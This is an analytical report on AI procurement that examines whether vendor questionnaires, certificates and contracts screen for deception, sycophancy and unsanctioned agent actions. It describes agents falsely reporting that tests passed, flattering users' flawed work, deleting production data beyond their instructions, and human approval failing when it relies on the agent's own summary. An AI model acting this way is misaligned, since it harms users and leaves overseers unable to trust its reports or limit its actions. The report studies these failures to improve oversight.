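# Does AI procurement screen for deception, sycophancy and unsanctioned agent actions?

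## What buyers would be screening for, and how AI is bought

AI procurement is how companies and public bodies choose, buy and oversee AI systems built by others. Many organizations have no other way to get AI. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* and found that five of the cities could not develop AI themselves.

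Buyers check a supplier through questionnaires, certificates, trials and contract terms. Most of these checks were developed for ordinary software, which either does what its programmers wrote or breaks. AI systems built on language models can also mislead the person using them or do something nobody asked for, even when the product is working and nobody is attacking it. Behavioral trustworthiness is the degree to which an AI system is honest, does not flatter, and stays within what its user or operator authorized, including when no one is attacking it. Deception, sycophancy and unsanctioned agent actions undermine it.

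### The three behaviors

Deception means leading people to believe something false. Suppose a software team asks an AI agent (a system that uses tools and acts over several steps) to fix a fault and test the fix. The agent changes the code, runs no tests, and reports that every test passed. If it had run the tests and they had passed but missed a second fault, the report would have been an honest error.

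Researchers disagree about whether deception depends on what a model believes and intends. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) limits deception to deliberate attempts to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) discusses a looser, behavioral definition, under which a system deceives if it systematically induces false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, whether or not it has beliefs or goals of its own. The looser definition suits buyers because they can't establish what a model believes, but they can check an agent's activity log to see whether it ran the tests it claims to have run.

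Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. For example, a sales manager shows an assistant a revenue forecast that counts one large customer twice, and mentions being proud of it. The assistant calls the forecast sound. This is sycophantic if the assistant would have caught the error had the manager not mentioned being proud. If it would have missed the error either way, it is merely inaccurate. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) applies this test, counting agreement as sycophantic only where the model demonstrably knows the right answer under a neutral prompt. Sycophancy also includes more than agreement. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) starts from the popular definition, favoring answers that match a user's beliefs over truthful ones, and adds a wider notion of social sycophancy.

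An unsanctioned agent action is one that exceeds the authority the agent's user or operator gave it. For example, a clerk asks an agent to read customer records and summarize the complaints, and the agent also deletes records it takes for duplicates. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* that this is a failure even if the deletion is harmless, because the agent's ability to delete a file does not give it permission to do so. An agent can also exceed its authority by reading data. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) distinguishes actions the task didn't authorize from unauthorized data access, such as reading someone's bank activity to help with a trip budget.

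*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites two real cases in which coding agents destroyed data. An agent from the coding company Replit destroyed more than 1,200 records during a 2025 deployment, and in 2026 the coding agent Cursor erased the production database of a company called PocketOS, together with its backup.

### Why the usual checks miss them

Procurement already screens for many problems related to these behaviors. Data security keeps outsiders away from the buyer's information, but an agent that deletes records is using access the buyer gave it. Privacy review covers what personal data a supplier collects and where the data go. It may catch some overreach, but it rarely covers whether a particular task required a particular file. Bias testing looks for unequal treatment of groups, so it can miss an assistant that flatters everyone equally. Accuracy tests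 normally use neutral questions, which a sycophantic model answers best.

Access controls do better. An agent with read-only credentials cannot delete anything, and a careful buyer would issue them. But many useful jobs need wider permissions. Someone who wants an agent to clean up a mailbox has to let it delete mail, and the limit on what it deletes is then an instruction in ordinary English that the agent has to interpret.

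Resistance to attack is the check that buyers could most easily mistake for a test of behavior. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in something the AI system will read, such as a web page or an e-mail, hoping that the system will obey them. A prompt-injection test plants such instructions and records whether the system follows them. This measures how well the system resists outsiders, but not how it behaves when its only instructions come from its own user.

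Zhang and colleagues measured how often agents overstep with and without a malicious injection. They built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of agents overstepping and ran them with four models in three harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. For 87 tasks, the researchers made matched versions, one with a malicious injection and one with only ordinary pressure from the user's instructions or the working environment. Agents overstepped in 17.6% of the runs with an injection and 23.5% of the runs without one, and all four models overstepped more often without an injection. The tasks deliberately include circumstances that tempt agents to overstep, so 23.5% is not an estimate of how often they do so in an average office. But a buyer who tests only for injection misses the condition in which these agents overstepped more often.

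### The steps of a purchase

*Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2026) divides procurement into six phases, from needs assessment to operational monitoring. IEEE SA, the standards body of the engineers' association IEEE, sets out five stages for government buyers. This section uses seven steps, which are enough to follow the evidence. Most of the detail below comes from public purchases because they are better documented. Private buyers consider some different factors.

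**Requirements.** The department that wants the tool decides what it should do, often with help from IT or procurement staff. Its evidence at this stage is mostly market research and sales talk. City employees told Johnson and colleagues that vendors' demonstrations, which resembled sales pitches, shaped what the cities thought AI could do and what could go wrong with it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), an audit by the US Congress's watchdog office, describes vendors introducing products to agencies that had set no AI requirements.

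In a **request for proposals (RFP)**, the buyer publishes a document stating what it wants and how it will judge bids. Evaluators then score the vendors' written proposals. A procurement specialist in one city showed interviewers a past IT purchase in which ten evaluators gave each vendor 1 to 15 points on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications. The evaluators met to compare scores and picked about three vendors for a live demonstration. If the criteria don't include honesty, a vendor loses no points for offering a dishonest product.

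In a **questionnaire**, the vendor answers standard questions about itself, and IT, security or privacy specialists read the answers. Johnson and colleagues found that IT reviews commonly covered security, usability, ease of set-up and compatibility with existing systems. Reviewers did not usually ask whether the product worked as claimed, because traditional software review assumes the programming is correct. Vendors did not volunteer basic information. One city bought a chatbot service without discussing the risk of wrong answers with the vendor. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025) lists sharper questions that anyone could ask an AI company, including which benchmarks it uses to test for sycophancy before release and how it keeps measures of accuracy separate from measures of user satisfaction.

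**Certificates.** An outside auditor applies a standard that somebody else wrote, and the buyer typically sees the certificate and perhaps a summary. The certificate's value depends on the standard. Some standards cover how an organization runs its processes but not how its product behaves.

**Trial.** Future users and technical staff try the product, and the sponsoring department usually judges the result. This is the first step at which a buyer could observe the product's behavior directly, but it often doesn't happen. According to GAO's summary, federal guidance specifies what agencies' contracts should contain but only encourages agencies to test AI before awarding one. Officials at all five agencies in the audit described early testing and continuous evaluation as a challenge. The cities had to sign contracts before they could access systems behind a vendor's paywall.

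A trial can also fail to detect these behaviours. Checking only that the agent finished the job misses oversteps, which occurred in 19.1% of the completed runs in experiments by Zhang and colleagues. A satisfaction survey can miss sycophancy because users can enjoy agreement that misleads them, a pattern that *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports from earlier experiments. The wording of the test also affects the result. When Qu and colleagues gave the coding agent Claude Code tasks with a written statement of what it was allowed to touch, it never overstepped. When they deleted only that statement, it overstepped in 17.1% of runs. A trial with carefully written instructions will therefore understate how often a product oversteps when its everyday users write "tidy this up".

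**Contract.** Lawyers and procurement officers settle the terms, usually starting from one side's template. They work from what the earlier steps produced, so a behavior that nobody asked about is unlikely to appear in the contract. The cities' templates covered matters such as data security standards and data ownership, and one vendor manager described negotiating who would pay if a resident sued over bias. Some employees came to regret terms they had agreed to once harms surfaced after deployment, and cities often did not renegotiate. As a remedy, Abbasi and colleagues propose contracts with acceptance conditions, which specify scenarios that the system must handle properly, with representative users, before it goes live. Their paper is conceptual and leaves testing the proposal in practice to later work.

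**Monitoring.** After deployment, the contract manager and the system's owner monitor its performance using logs, user complaints and the vendor's reports. They also decide, or should decide, whether to accept updates. A new version of the model can behave differently from the one the buyer tried, in which case the evidence from every earlier step describes only the old version.

Cities acquire plenty of AI without most of this process. In several of the cities, an employee could put a cheap subscription on a purchasing card or start using a free tool without a solicitation, a negotiated contract or, in some places, any review. Cities also bought AI through another government's contract ("piggybacking"), often without adding terms of their own. The seven-city sample skews towards large cities, and practice has surely changed since the interviews ended in June 2024. Still, any instrument that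 works through the RFP or the contract reaches only the purchases that have one.

### From model developer to buyer

The company that sells an AI product is often not the company that trained the model inside it. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) gives the example of one organization that trains a language model and another that adapts it for a healthcare app. The former is the model developer, the role that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI play, and the latter is an application vendor. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, call an organization upstream of another if it supplies something that the other's AI work depends on. A hospital that buys the app sits downstream of both companies, but it signs a contract only with the vendor. The vendor has its own agreement with the developer, which the hospital may never read. (Organizations that subscribe to a developer's own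 chatbot do deal with the developer directly.)

The arrangement separates the people who know about a model's behavior from the people affected by it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) says that each company keeps its knowledge of risks to itself, most likely for commercial confidentiality, and that some risks arise only when parts are combined, so no single supplier knows of them. One such part is the system prompt, the standing instructions a company places before the user's input. According to *Position is Power* (2025), each organization in the chain can add a system prompt but can't see those added by the others.

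The coding agents that Qu and colleagues tested show how much the vendor's layer matters. The same model, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, took out-of-scope actions in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product around it. OpenHands, the only one of the four products that stops to ask before continuing, did so in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model inside it, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for the three more permissive products. A developer's system card, its published report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards, is therefore useful evidence about the model but weak evidence about the app, which the vendor would have to test directly.

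Buyers can try to use their contracts with vendors to impose requirements on the AI's developer. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of US federal agencies, tried this in a March 2026 draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026). The draft calls the developer the "Service Provider" and makes the contractor responsible for its compliance. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explains that a revised proposal in June extended duties through the whole supply chain, to developers and integrators who may have signed nothing with the government. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, called this unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and build on. GSA issued its final language at the start of October, ahead of formal rulemaking,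 according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026).

### Four questions for every instrument

Questionnaires, certificates, tenders and contract clauses look very different on paper. Four questions make them comparable:

1. Does the instrument name the behavior?
2. Does it ask for test evidence?
3. Does it allow the buyer to compare vendors?
4. Does it attach a consequence to failure?

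Naming means referring recognizably to deception, sycophancy or unsanctioned action; "responsible AI" does not count. Test evidence is a result from running the system, not a policy about it. Comparison requires vendors to measure the same thing in the same way, which for most behaviors depends on scores that are comparable across developers. A consequence can be a lost point, a rejected bid, a withheld certificate or a right to terminate the contract.

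An instrument can do well on naming the behavior but fail on every other criterion. In an invented example, a buyer's questionnaire includes the question "Do you have measures in place to prevent your AI system from deceiving users?" and the vendor answers, "Yes. Our AI policy prohibits deceptive output, and we build on a leading model whose developer trains it for honesty."

The item names deception and the reply addresses it, but the reply offers no evidence, only a policy and another company's training. Every competitor can write the same "yes", and an evaluator would have to give them all the same mark, so the answer doesn't help the buyer compare them. The item sets no threshold for rejection and the reply does not become a term of the contract, so if, three months later, the product reports tests it never ran, the buyer is no better off than if it had not asked.

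A version that met all four criteria would be longer and more expensive. The buyer might supply 200 tasks and require every bidder to run its finished product on them and disclose the share of final reports that claim a step missing from the activity log. It would exclude bidders above a set rate and write that rate into the contract as a warranty. Somebody would have to write the tasks, keep them secret until the test so that vendors couldn't tune their products to pass, and check the logs.

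## Standard vendor questionnaires: what AI-CAIQ, SIG and HECVAT ask

A buyer that lacks the resources to write and grade its own tests can start from an existing questionnaire. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a nonprofit that publishes security standards for cloud computing, offers the AI-CAIQ for AI products. EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, offers HECVAT to colleges and universities. Shared Assessments, a membership organization for people who manage supplier risk, sells the SIG.

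AI-CAIQ and HECVAT both developed from older security questionnaires. Their AI questions cover in detail what a system can access and who supervises it, but barely address whether its answers are truthful.

### How a shared questionnaire works

A vendor with 300 customers could face 300 different sets of security questions. A shared questionnaire lets it answer once and give every customer the same document. Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don't Build Trust. Adoption Does* (2026) presents this as the main attraction of CSA's program. CSA's public registry holds more than 3,400 assessments, including assessments of ordinary cloud services.

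CSA begins with the AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of controls, which are safeguards or procedures that an organization should have in place to meet a standard. A CSA working group maintains the catalogue with help from outside reviewers. It contains 247 controls in 18 subject areas, and the accompanying questionnaire has 320 questions (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*).

The vendor fills in the questionnaire about itself, answering whether it has each control. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) gives "Are audit policies reviewed annually?" as an example question. The form also has a section where the vendor justifies its answers and supplies evidence. A separate guide, the Alliance's *Filling in the AI‑CAIQ* (2025), explains which columns to complete and how.

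The vendor can then submit the form to CSA's registry. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program*, both levels of its AI scheme use the same form. Level 1 is a self-assessment, and at Level 2 an outside auditor also examines the vendor. ClawSecure, a security product for AI agents, has had a Level 1 listing since March 2026. In that listing, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) describes the AI-CAIQ as a set of yes/no questions that a customer or auditor may want to ask.

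Vendors can also have CSA's software score their answers. Knowles (2025), in *Cloud Security Alliance launches Valid-AI-ted tool for STAR checks*, reports that the tool uses a language model to check the quality of self-assessments and returns a score with suggestions for improvement. The score measures the quality of the answers, so a vendor can raise it by rewriting them without changing the product.

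Each college that uses HECVAT chooses which categories count towards a vendor's score. It can also mark questions as "non-negotiable", which gathers them in one place for review. Volunteers from higher education wrote the AI questions, according to EDUCAUSE Review's *HECVAT 4* (2025), and a vendor needs to complete the form only once a year. A central index held completed forms until July 2025. Vendors and colleges now exchange them directly, according to *HECVAT 4.0*, a guide from SaltyCloud, which sells software for managing these questionnaires.

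A yearly form works well for facts that change slowly, such as whether a vendor encrypts its backups, but poorly for a language model's behavior, because the vendor may replace the model several times before the next form is due. For audits, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) lists the deployment of a new model among the changes that should trigger a fresh assessment.

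The SIG works on the same principle, but Shared Assessments sells it under license and its AI questions are not freely available, so the counts below exclude it. A buyer with a license can check it roughly by searching the AI section for words such as "mislead", "flatter" and "unauthorized", and then reading the questions about agents in full.

### What the AI-CAIQ's controls cover

Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* lists the titles of all 243 controls in the matrix's previous version. None of the titles mentions deception, honesty, sycophancy or flattery, and two mention agents. A large share of the controls cover general IT security, including cabling, clean desks and automatic lock screens.

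Version 1.1 has four more controls. Bregkou describes the update as aligning the matrix with CSA's general cloud security catalogue, and mentions no changes that concern honesty or flattery.

A title can be narrower than the control beneath it, so the wording in version 1.1 matters more. Three of the closest controls limit what an agent can reach:

- **Agents Security Boundaries (AIS-11)** is one short sentence: "Establish security boundaries for agents." CSA's guidance adds that the boundaries should reflect the agent's role, the sensitivity of the data and the environment it runs in. It recommends penetration tests and checks of access controls, which establish whether the boundary holds but not what the agent does inside it.
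- **AI Sandboxing (AIS-13)** has the vendor isolate the tools and plugins its AI uses, to prevent "unintended interactions" with important systems or data. Of all these controls, this one comes closest to naming an unsanctioned action.
- **Agent Access Restriction** (IAM-19 in the old list, IAM-18 in version 1.1) limits an agent to the tools and plugins it needs for the task at hand.

The next three deal with supervision and filtering. Human supervision (GRC-15) calls for processes that keep people in control of the system. The guidance suggests checkpoints where a person approves high-impact decisions, records of every override, and regular reviews of whether the supervision works.

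The Guardrails control (formerly TVM-11, now TVM-13) covers technical safeguards. CSA suggests input and output filters, an emergency stop, and a confidence threshold below which the system must hand over to a person. The threshold could catch a system that is unsure of its answer, but it would miss one that is confident and wrong, or one that reports high confidence because the user clearly wants it to sound confident.

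Output Validation (formerly AIS-09, now AIS-10) requires the vendor to filter or block outputs that match "adversarial patterns, failure patterns and unwanted behaviour". A buyer could stretch "unwanted behaviour" to cover deception, because the control leaves the definition to the organization's own policies, but CSA's examples are harmful or non-compliant outputs. Its examples of failure patterns are biased or incorrect outputs. A false report that "all tests passed" might count as incorrect, but a filter that checks only the text of the report can't detect that it is false.

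Model Continuous Monitoring (MDS-10) has the vendor track performance over time and look for sudden shifts, which could reveal an update that made a model worse. But an assistant that flattered users from the first day would show no shift, and the metrics CSA suggests, such as statistical drift, do not measure flattery.

CSA could have gone further, as its treatment of bias shows. Bias and Fairness Assessment (GRC-11) calls for organizations to evaluate their systems for bias regularly. The guidance calls for them to document metrics and thresholds. It also calls for model developers to include fairness in the tests a model must pass before promotion, and lists three statistical measures they could use. A similar control on sycophancy could have organizations measure how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees, set a threshold, and repeat the test after each update.

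Alignment comes up once in the guidance on protecting models against attack (MDS-07). CSA advises developers to use "forward and backward alignment techniques" to make the model consistent and less susceptible to attack. Researchers use "forward alignment" to mean training a model towards its intended behavior and "backward alignment" to mean checking the result afterwards. CSA marks the control's shared guidance "not applicable" because hardening a model requires access to the model itself, so a vendor that rents its model from a large developer has little to answer for this control.

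CSA also publishes comparisons between its matrix and other frameworks, including AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents. They record whether the other framework covers each of CSA's 247 controls. Bregkou counts 110 controls with no counterpart in the AI risk frameworks of NIST, the US standards agency. The comparisons show where CSA's matrix goes beyond other frameworks, but they would not show a buyer which behaviors the matrix itself leaves out.

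### What HECVAT asks about AI

HECVAT 4 has 321 questions, including 32 on AI, 69 on privacy and 19 on accessibility, by SaltyCloud's count. The AI questions appear only if the vendor says its product uses AI or will do so within 12 months. The vendor then states whether the product uses machine learning, a large language model or both, and the form shows the matching questions.

All vendors with AI features answer questions about governance, including whether they have an AI policy and a formal way of managing risk. The form also covers whether they can quickly switch off the AI features, log what the AI does in enough detail to investigate an incident, and remove sensitive data from the system's memory. For language models, it adds questions about default privileges, limits on the tools and plugins a model can call, and human approval of sensitive or high-impact actions.

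This is a sensible list for a college worried about an agent with too much access, but none of the topics SaltyCloud reports concerns honesty or flattery. One question covers whether the vendor trains its AI on what users type or upload, which matters for privacy. A follow-up about whether the vendor also trains on users' ratings would address a recognized cause of sycophancy, since people often rate agreement highly.

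HECVAT makes it harder for a vendor to give a bare "yes". According to SaltyCloud, both "yes" and "no" lead to requests for more detail, and a vendor that answers "no" must explain what it does instead. The answers to the GovAI Coalition's form give some evidence of how good such explanations tend to be.

The table counts how many items refer to each behavior.

| What the item refers to | AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3 (243 control titles) | HECVAT 4 (22 AI topics) |
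|---|---:|---:|
| Deception | 0 | 0 |
| Sycophancy | 0 | 0 |
| Unsanctioned agent action, by name | 0 | 0 |
| Limits on what an AI system can do, or human supervision of it | 5 | 4 |

The first column counts titles in Open Security Architecture's list. The five in the last row are agent boundaries, agent access, sandboxing, guardrails and human supervision. The second column counts the topics into which SaltyCloud groups HECVAT's governance, risk and model-specific questions. The four in its last row are default privileges, tool restrictions, human approval and the off switch. Neither column counts logging or quotas on computing resources. Another reader might change the last row by one or two, and a generous one might read CSA's sandboxing control as naming unsanctioned actions because it mentions unintended interactions.

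Other questionnaires treat agents similarly. Risk Ledger, which runs a platform for checking suppliers, asks suppliers whether they use AI internally to make decisions or take actions without a person approving the outcome first. The question explicitly includes agents that act on systems or data on a user's behalf. A buyer who sees a "yes" learns that the supplier's AI can act without prior approval, but not how often the agents do something they shouldn't.

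### Whether access limits make questions about behavior unnecessary

A security specialist could defend these questionnaires as follows. Buyers can't see inside a model and have no agreed way to measure its honesty, but they can control what it can access. An agent without permission to delete records can't delete them, whether by mistake, through overconfidence or because an attacker told it to. Such limits are also easy to verify, and they keep working when the model changes.

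In experiments by Qu and colleagues, the coding product that stopped to ask before continuing overstepped far less than the others, though it still did so sometimes. This is a strong argument for asking about access first.

A hypothetical example shows where the argument fails. A company uses an agent to pay suppliers. The agent can read invoices and purchase orders and make payments of up to $1,000. A manager approves each day's payments based on a summary the agent writes.

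| What the agent does | Do the access limits stop it? | Does the manager's approval stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes old invoices | Yes, it can only read them | Not needed |
| Tries to pay $5,000 | Yes | Not needed |
| Pays a $400 invoice twice, against instructions | No, the payment is under the limit | Only if the manager spots the duplicate |
| Reports that it matched every invoice to an order, after skipping 40 | No | No, if the manager relies on the report |
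| Calls the manager's flawed cash forecast sound | No | No, there is nothing to approve |

Access limits handle the first two actions well. The duplicate payment is harder because the agent is using a permission it needs for its job. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies deploying agents, similarly says that credentials can let an agent into a system without settling what it may do there. The company could have the payment system reject duplicate invoice numbers, but that would fix only this case, and somebody would have to anticipate the next one.

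Human approval is meant to cover the cases nobody thought of. It works when the person sees and understands what the agent is about to do. A manager can easily judge a request to delete a named folder, but checking every payment in a batch of 200 against the original documents would mean doing the agent's job. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) describes where supervision methods fail and where no existing method is enough, and treats whether meaningful supervision is possible in a given deployment as an open question.

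The manager in the example approves payments based on the agent's summary, so if the agent misstates its work, the manager approves payments they would otherwise have questioned. Adding approval steps doesn't help if each one relies on another summary from the same agent.

Logs are a better defense. If the payment system keeps its own record of which purchase orders the agent opened, the company can find the 40 it skipped. CSA's matrix and HECVAT both already call for logging, so with little extra work a questionnaire could ask how often the agent reports steps that are missing from the log.

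Flattery is even harder to catch with tool restrictions, output filters or human supervision. An assistant needs no permissions to tell a manager that a bad forecast is sound, so restricting its tools doesn't help. An output filter would find nothing harmful in the sentence. The manager supervising the assistant is also the one being flattered, and may well be pleased with the answer. Detecting the problem requires comparing the assistant's assessments of the forecast with and without the manager's opinion attached.

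Access limits are therefore a good substitute for screening when an agent's worst actions would require permissions it doesn't need. They help less when an agent misuses permissions it does need, and they do very little to prevent false reports or sycophancy. For example, a product that only drafts text may need almost no access restrictions and still regularly mislead its users.

### The four questions

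Neither CSA's list of control titles nor the reported topics in HECVAT mentions deception or sycophancy. Both partly cover unsanctioned actions, through human approval and limits on agents' tools.

CSA's form only partly covers test evidence. It has room for evidence, and its guidance recommends testing for bias and testing agents' boundaries. But a vendor can answer the question about agents by writing "we restrict our agents' tools" and attaching an access policy, without running the agent on any task. At Level 2, an auditor independently checks the vendor's controls, but has no reason to test for flattery if the controls don't mention it.

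**Does it allow the buyer to compare vendors?** Security Boulevard says CSA's registry gives buyers a consistent basis for comparison, and this is true of controls. A buyer can compare two forms and see that one vendor isolates its agents' tools and another does not. If both do, one vendor's agent could still overstep in 1% of tasks and the other's in 20%, and the forms would not show the difference. Colleges also set their own weights for HECVAT scores, so identical answers can score well at one college and badly at another.

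**Does it attach a consequence to failure?** The questionnaires leave this to the buyer. A college can treat a HECVAT item as non-negotiable and reject a vendor over it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* goes a little further. It has auditors check whether an organization that uses AI makes its vendors prove that they have fixed problems, and whether anyone formally accepts the risk when a fix has to wait. These provisions apply to whatever problems the earlier questions reveal.

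EDUCAUSE's *Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit* permits colleges to modify HECVAT for their own needs, free of charge, so they don't have to wait for the next edition. A college could add a question about false reports, mark it non-negotiable and ask for the test results. Its vendors would then have to produce an answer that no other customer's form requires, and shared questionnaires exist to avoid that duplicated work. Large vendors may decline to do this for a small college.

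## The GovAI Coalition FactSheet: what vendors answer

Researchers have read and scored vendors' answers to one widely used questionnaire, the GovAI Coalition's AI FactSheet. The completed forms show whether vendors tell buyers what they want to know, which the questions alone can't show.

The coalition is a network of US public agencies, mainly state and local. San José, California, proposed it in 2023 after vendors hesitated to answer the city's questions about privacy and data use, according to the GovAI Coalition's *Government AI Coalition* page. Staff in other agencies had the same trouble, and about 50 agencies took part in the first meeting that November. The coalition published the FactSheet in March 2024. It has since grown to more than 3,000 members in 900 agencies, according to Kim and Kesari (2026) in *How State Governments Should Purchase AI to Ensure Fair, Transparent, and Accountable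 Use*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists.

Vendors fill in one sheet for each AI system, and the coalition keeps the completed sheets in a searchable registry. Agencies can attach the form to a tender or send it to a vendor during early talks. In San José, the Digital Privacy Office first rates the risk of a proposed purchase, and only vendors of high-risk systems have to complete a sheet. Cybersecurity and privacy staff then review the sheet, and testing follows.

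### Where evidence about behavior could go

The first version of the form, the GovAI Coalition's *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, has 23 fields. Two are for the names of the vendor and the system, and the rest are open questions with a blank box for the answer. Their topics include the system's purpose, training data, test data, updates, performance, bias and limitations. Another version, the *FactSheet for AI Systems*, adds a field on data protection.

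Neither version mentions deception, sycophancy or unsanctioned actions. The closest term is "hallucinations" (facts that a model invents), which both versions list as an example of an error. Still, several fields are broad enough for a willing vendor to report test results on all three behaviors. The last column of the table gives hypothetical examples.

| Field | What the vendor should describe | Behavioral evidence that would fit |
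|---|---|---|
| Performance metrics | Its metrics, its current results and how users can monitor them | The share of an agent's reports that claim a step missing from its log |
| Poor conditions | The system's limitations, its kinds of error and what makes them likelier | How often an assistant drops a correct answer when the user disagrees |
| Monitoring | How it spots problems, and whether people can override outputs | How often staff reverse an agent's action because it exceeded instructions |
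| Independent study | Any study of bias, accuracy or disparate impact, with methodology and results | An outside test of whether the system's statements about its own work are accurate |

The first version also includes a completed example, which the coalition took from IBM, for a fictitious company's audio classifier. The example reports three performance figures on AudioSet, a Google dataset, which shows vendors what a numerical answer looks like. But an audio classifier can't flatter anyone or exceed its instructions, so the example doesn't show chatbot vendors what an answer about behavior looks like.

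### What the completed sheets contain

In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 completed sheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025. They also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, for about 20 hours in total. Three of the four authors are at Carnegie Mellon University.

Two of the researchers scored the sheets separately using a three-point rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US nonprofit, then settled their disagreements by discussion. A 1 means little or no relevant information, a 2 partial information and a 3 substantive information. To earn a 3 for performance, a vendor has to explain how it tested the system, what it found, who ran the tests and when it will test again.

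Vendors did best at describing what their products are for, with 16 of the 39 sheets scoring a 3. On training data, 22 sheets scored a 1. One vendor wrote only that it had collected its data with "proprietary methods", and another that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Ten sheets scored a 2, typically because the vendor named a type of data, such as public government webpages, without saying whose it was.

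The answers about performance matter most for screening behavior. Of the 39 sheets, 21 contained no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned a metric, such as accuracy, without giving a number. The sheets that gave numbers usually described the test data only as internal or proprietary, as in "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". No vendor reported an evaluation on a public dataset, and no answer about performance metrics scored a 3.

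(The authors give two counts for the lowest score on evaluation. A summary covering both training data and evaluation puts it at 22 sheets, while the detailed passage on evaluation, which refers to the chart of scores, puts it at 21. The appendix has sample answers but no counts. The figure of 21 is probably right, since 22 is also the exact count for training data.)

Several vendors answered the performance question by citing business benefits. One reported that its product cut report-writing time by 70 to 90 percent, but a tool can save that much time and still misstate facts in the reports.

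The rubric has no category for honesty or for staying within instructions, so the study doesn't count how many vendors volunteered evidence of either. At most 18 of the 39 sheets could include such evidence, because no more than that had any results in the fields on performance and independent evaluation, where the researchers looked for them. The answers the researchers quote are about accuracy, precision and time saved. Some of the 39 products, such as one that detects objects in street images, have little or no way to flatter a user.

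The study has other limits. The GovAI Coalition (2025) counted more than 50 submitted sheets that August, so the 39 may not be the whole collection. The vendors had all chosen to join an effort to promote disclosure, and vendors that did not join may disclose less. The researchers found their interviewees largely through coalition meetings and existing contacts, which also favors people who care about AI governance. They also had to decide which fields to score under each rubric heading, and they describe the scores as indicative patterns.

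The study could also understate what vendors are willing to disclose. These sheets are public or can easily become so, and a vendor might reveal more in a confidential bid. The study is therefore good evidence about voluntary public self-reports, but weaker evidence about what a large customer can obtain in private.

### Why the numbers are missing

Many vendors treat the sheet as marketing. Because the registry is searchable, a sheet may be the first thing a potential customer reads about a product. One vendor told the researchers it wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its sheet, and another wanted more room to show how its product differed from the competition. In completed sheets, vendors promise to "revolutionize government operations" or offer "tireless" support. Polimorphic has posted its completed sheet, *GovAI Coalition Vendor Fact Sheet*, on its own website. Some buyers encourage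 the sales pitch. For example, a finance specialist in a small city wanted to hear how a product would solve the problem and did not care how the AI worked.

A marketplace like this can put candid vendors at a disadvantage. One vendor of an internal chatbot reported 79.5% precision against a target of 90% and scored a 2. Another claimed "high accuracy" for its internal chatbot without giving a figure and scored a 1. An official skimming the registry might well prefer the second chatbot. A vendor that disclosed how often its agent reports work it never did would take a bigger risk, because its competitors would probably publish no comparable figure that might make its own look good.

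Vendors also feared legal and competitive exposure. Public-records laws can let anyone, including a competitor, obtain what a vendor sends to an agency. "Everything's FOIAed," one vendor said, referring to the Freedom of Information Act. Vendors especially wanted to protect their prompts, internal rules of thumb and methods for adapting models. Small firms without legal departments worried most.

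Vendors that build on a model such as GPT-4 often told the researchers that they were unable, rather than unwilling, to describe its training data, licensing arrangements or internal workings. Several suggested adding standard entries for the most common models, so that vendors would not each have to describe the same model.

Secrecy and missing upstream information are good explanations for thin answers on training data, but weaker ones for missing test results. A vendor can test its finished product and publish the failure rate without revealing its prompts or knowing what the model was trained on. If it doesn't, the likelier reasons are the cost of the test and fear of a bad result.

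Vendors can't fill the gap just by passing on the model developer's claims either. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* audited 61 claims that 12 model creators had published about their models' performance, safety and reliability. Only 21% could be verified directly from the information released with them. The usual obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete test descriptions and lack of access to the evaluation's context. Chaudhury presents the audit as a proof of concept and used a custom rubric, so the percentage is rough.

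Agencies often lack staff who can judge a technical answer. Johnson and colleagues found that city employees struggled to interpret vendors' documentation. The coalition's own review mainly checks that a sheet is complete and leaves each agency to judge its accuracy. Many agencies therefore rely instead on SOC 2 reports, in which an auditor examines a company's controls over areas such as security, or on ISO certificates, which attest to how an organization runs its processes. A vendor can have both even if its assistant routinely agrees with users' mistakes.

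### The case for keeping the sheet

Kuehnert and colleagues argue that the FactSheet fails as a stand-alone assessment but works as the start of a conversation in which a vendor discloses more as trust grows. A city privacy specialist told them about a vendor that gave an honest but imperfect answer because it "felt safe in the relationship" and did not expect a "gotcha".

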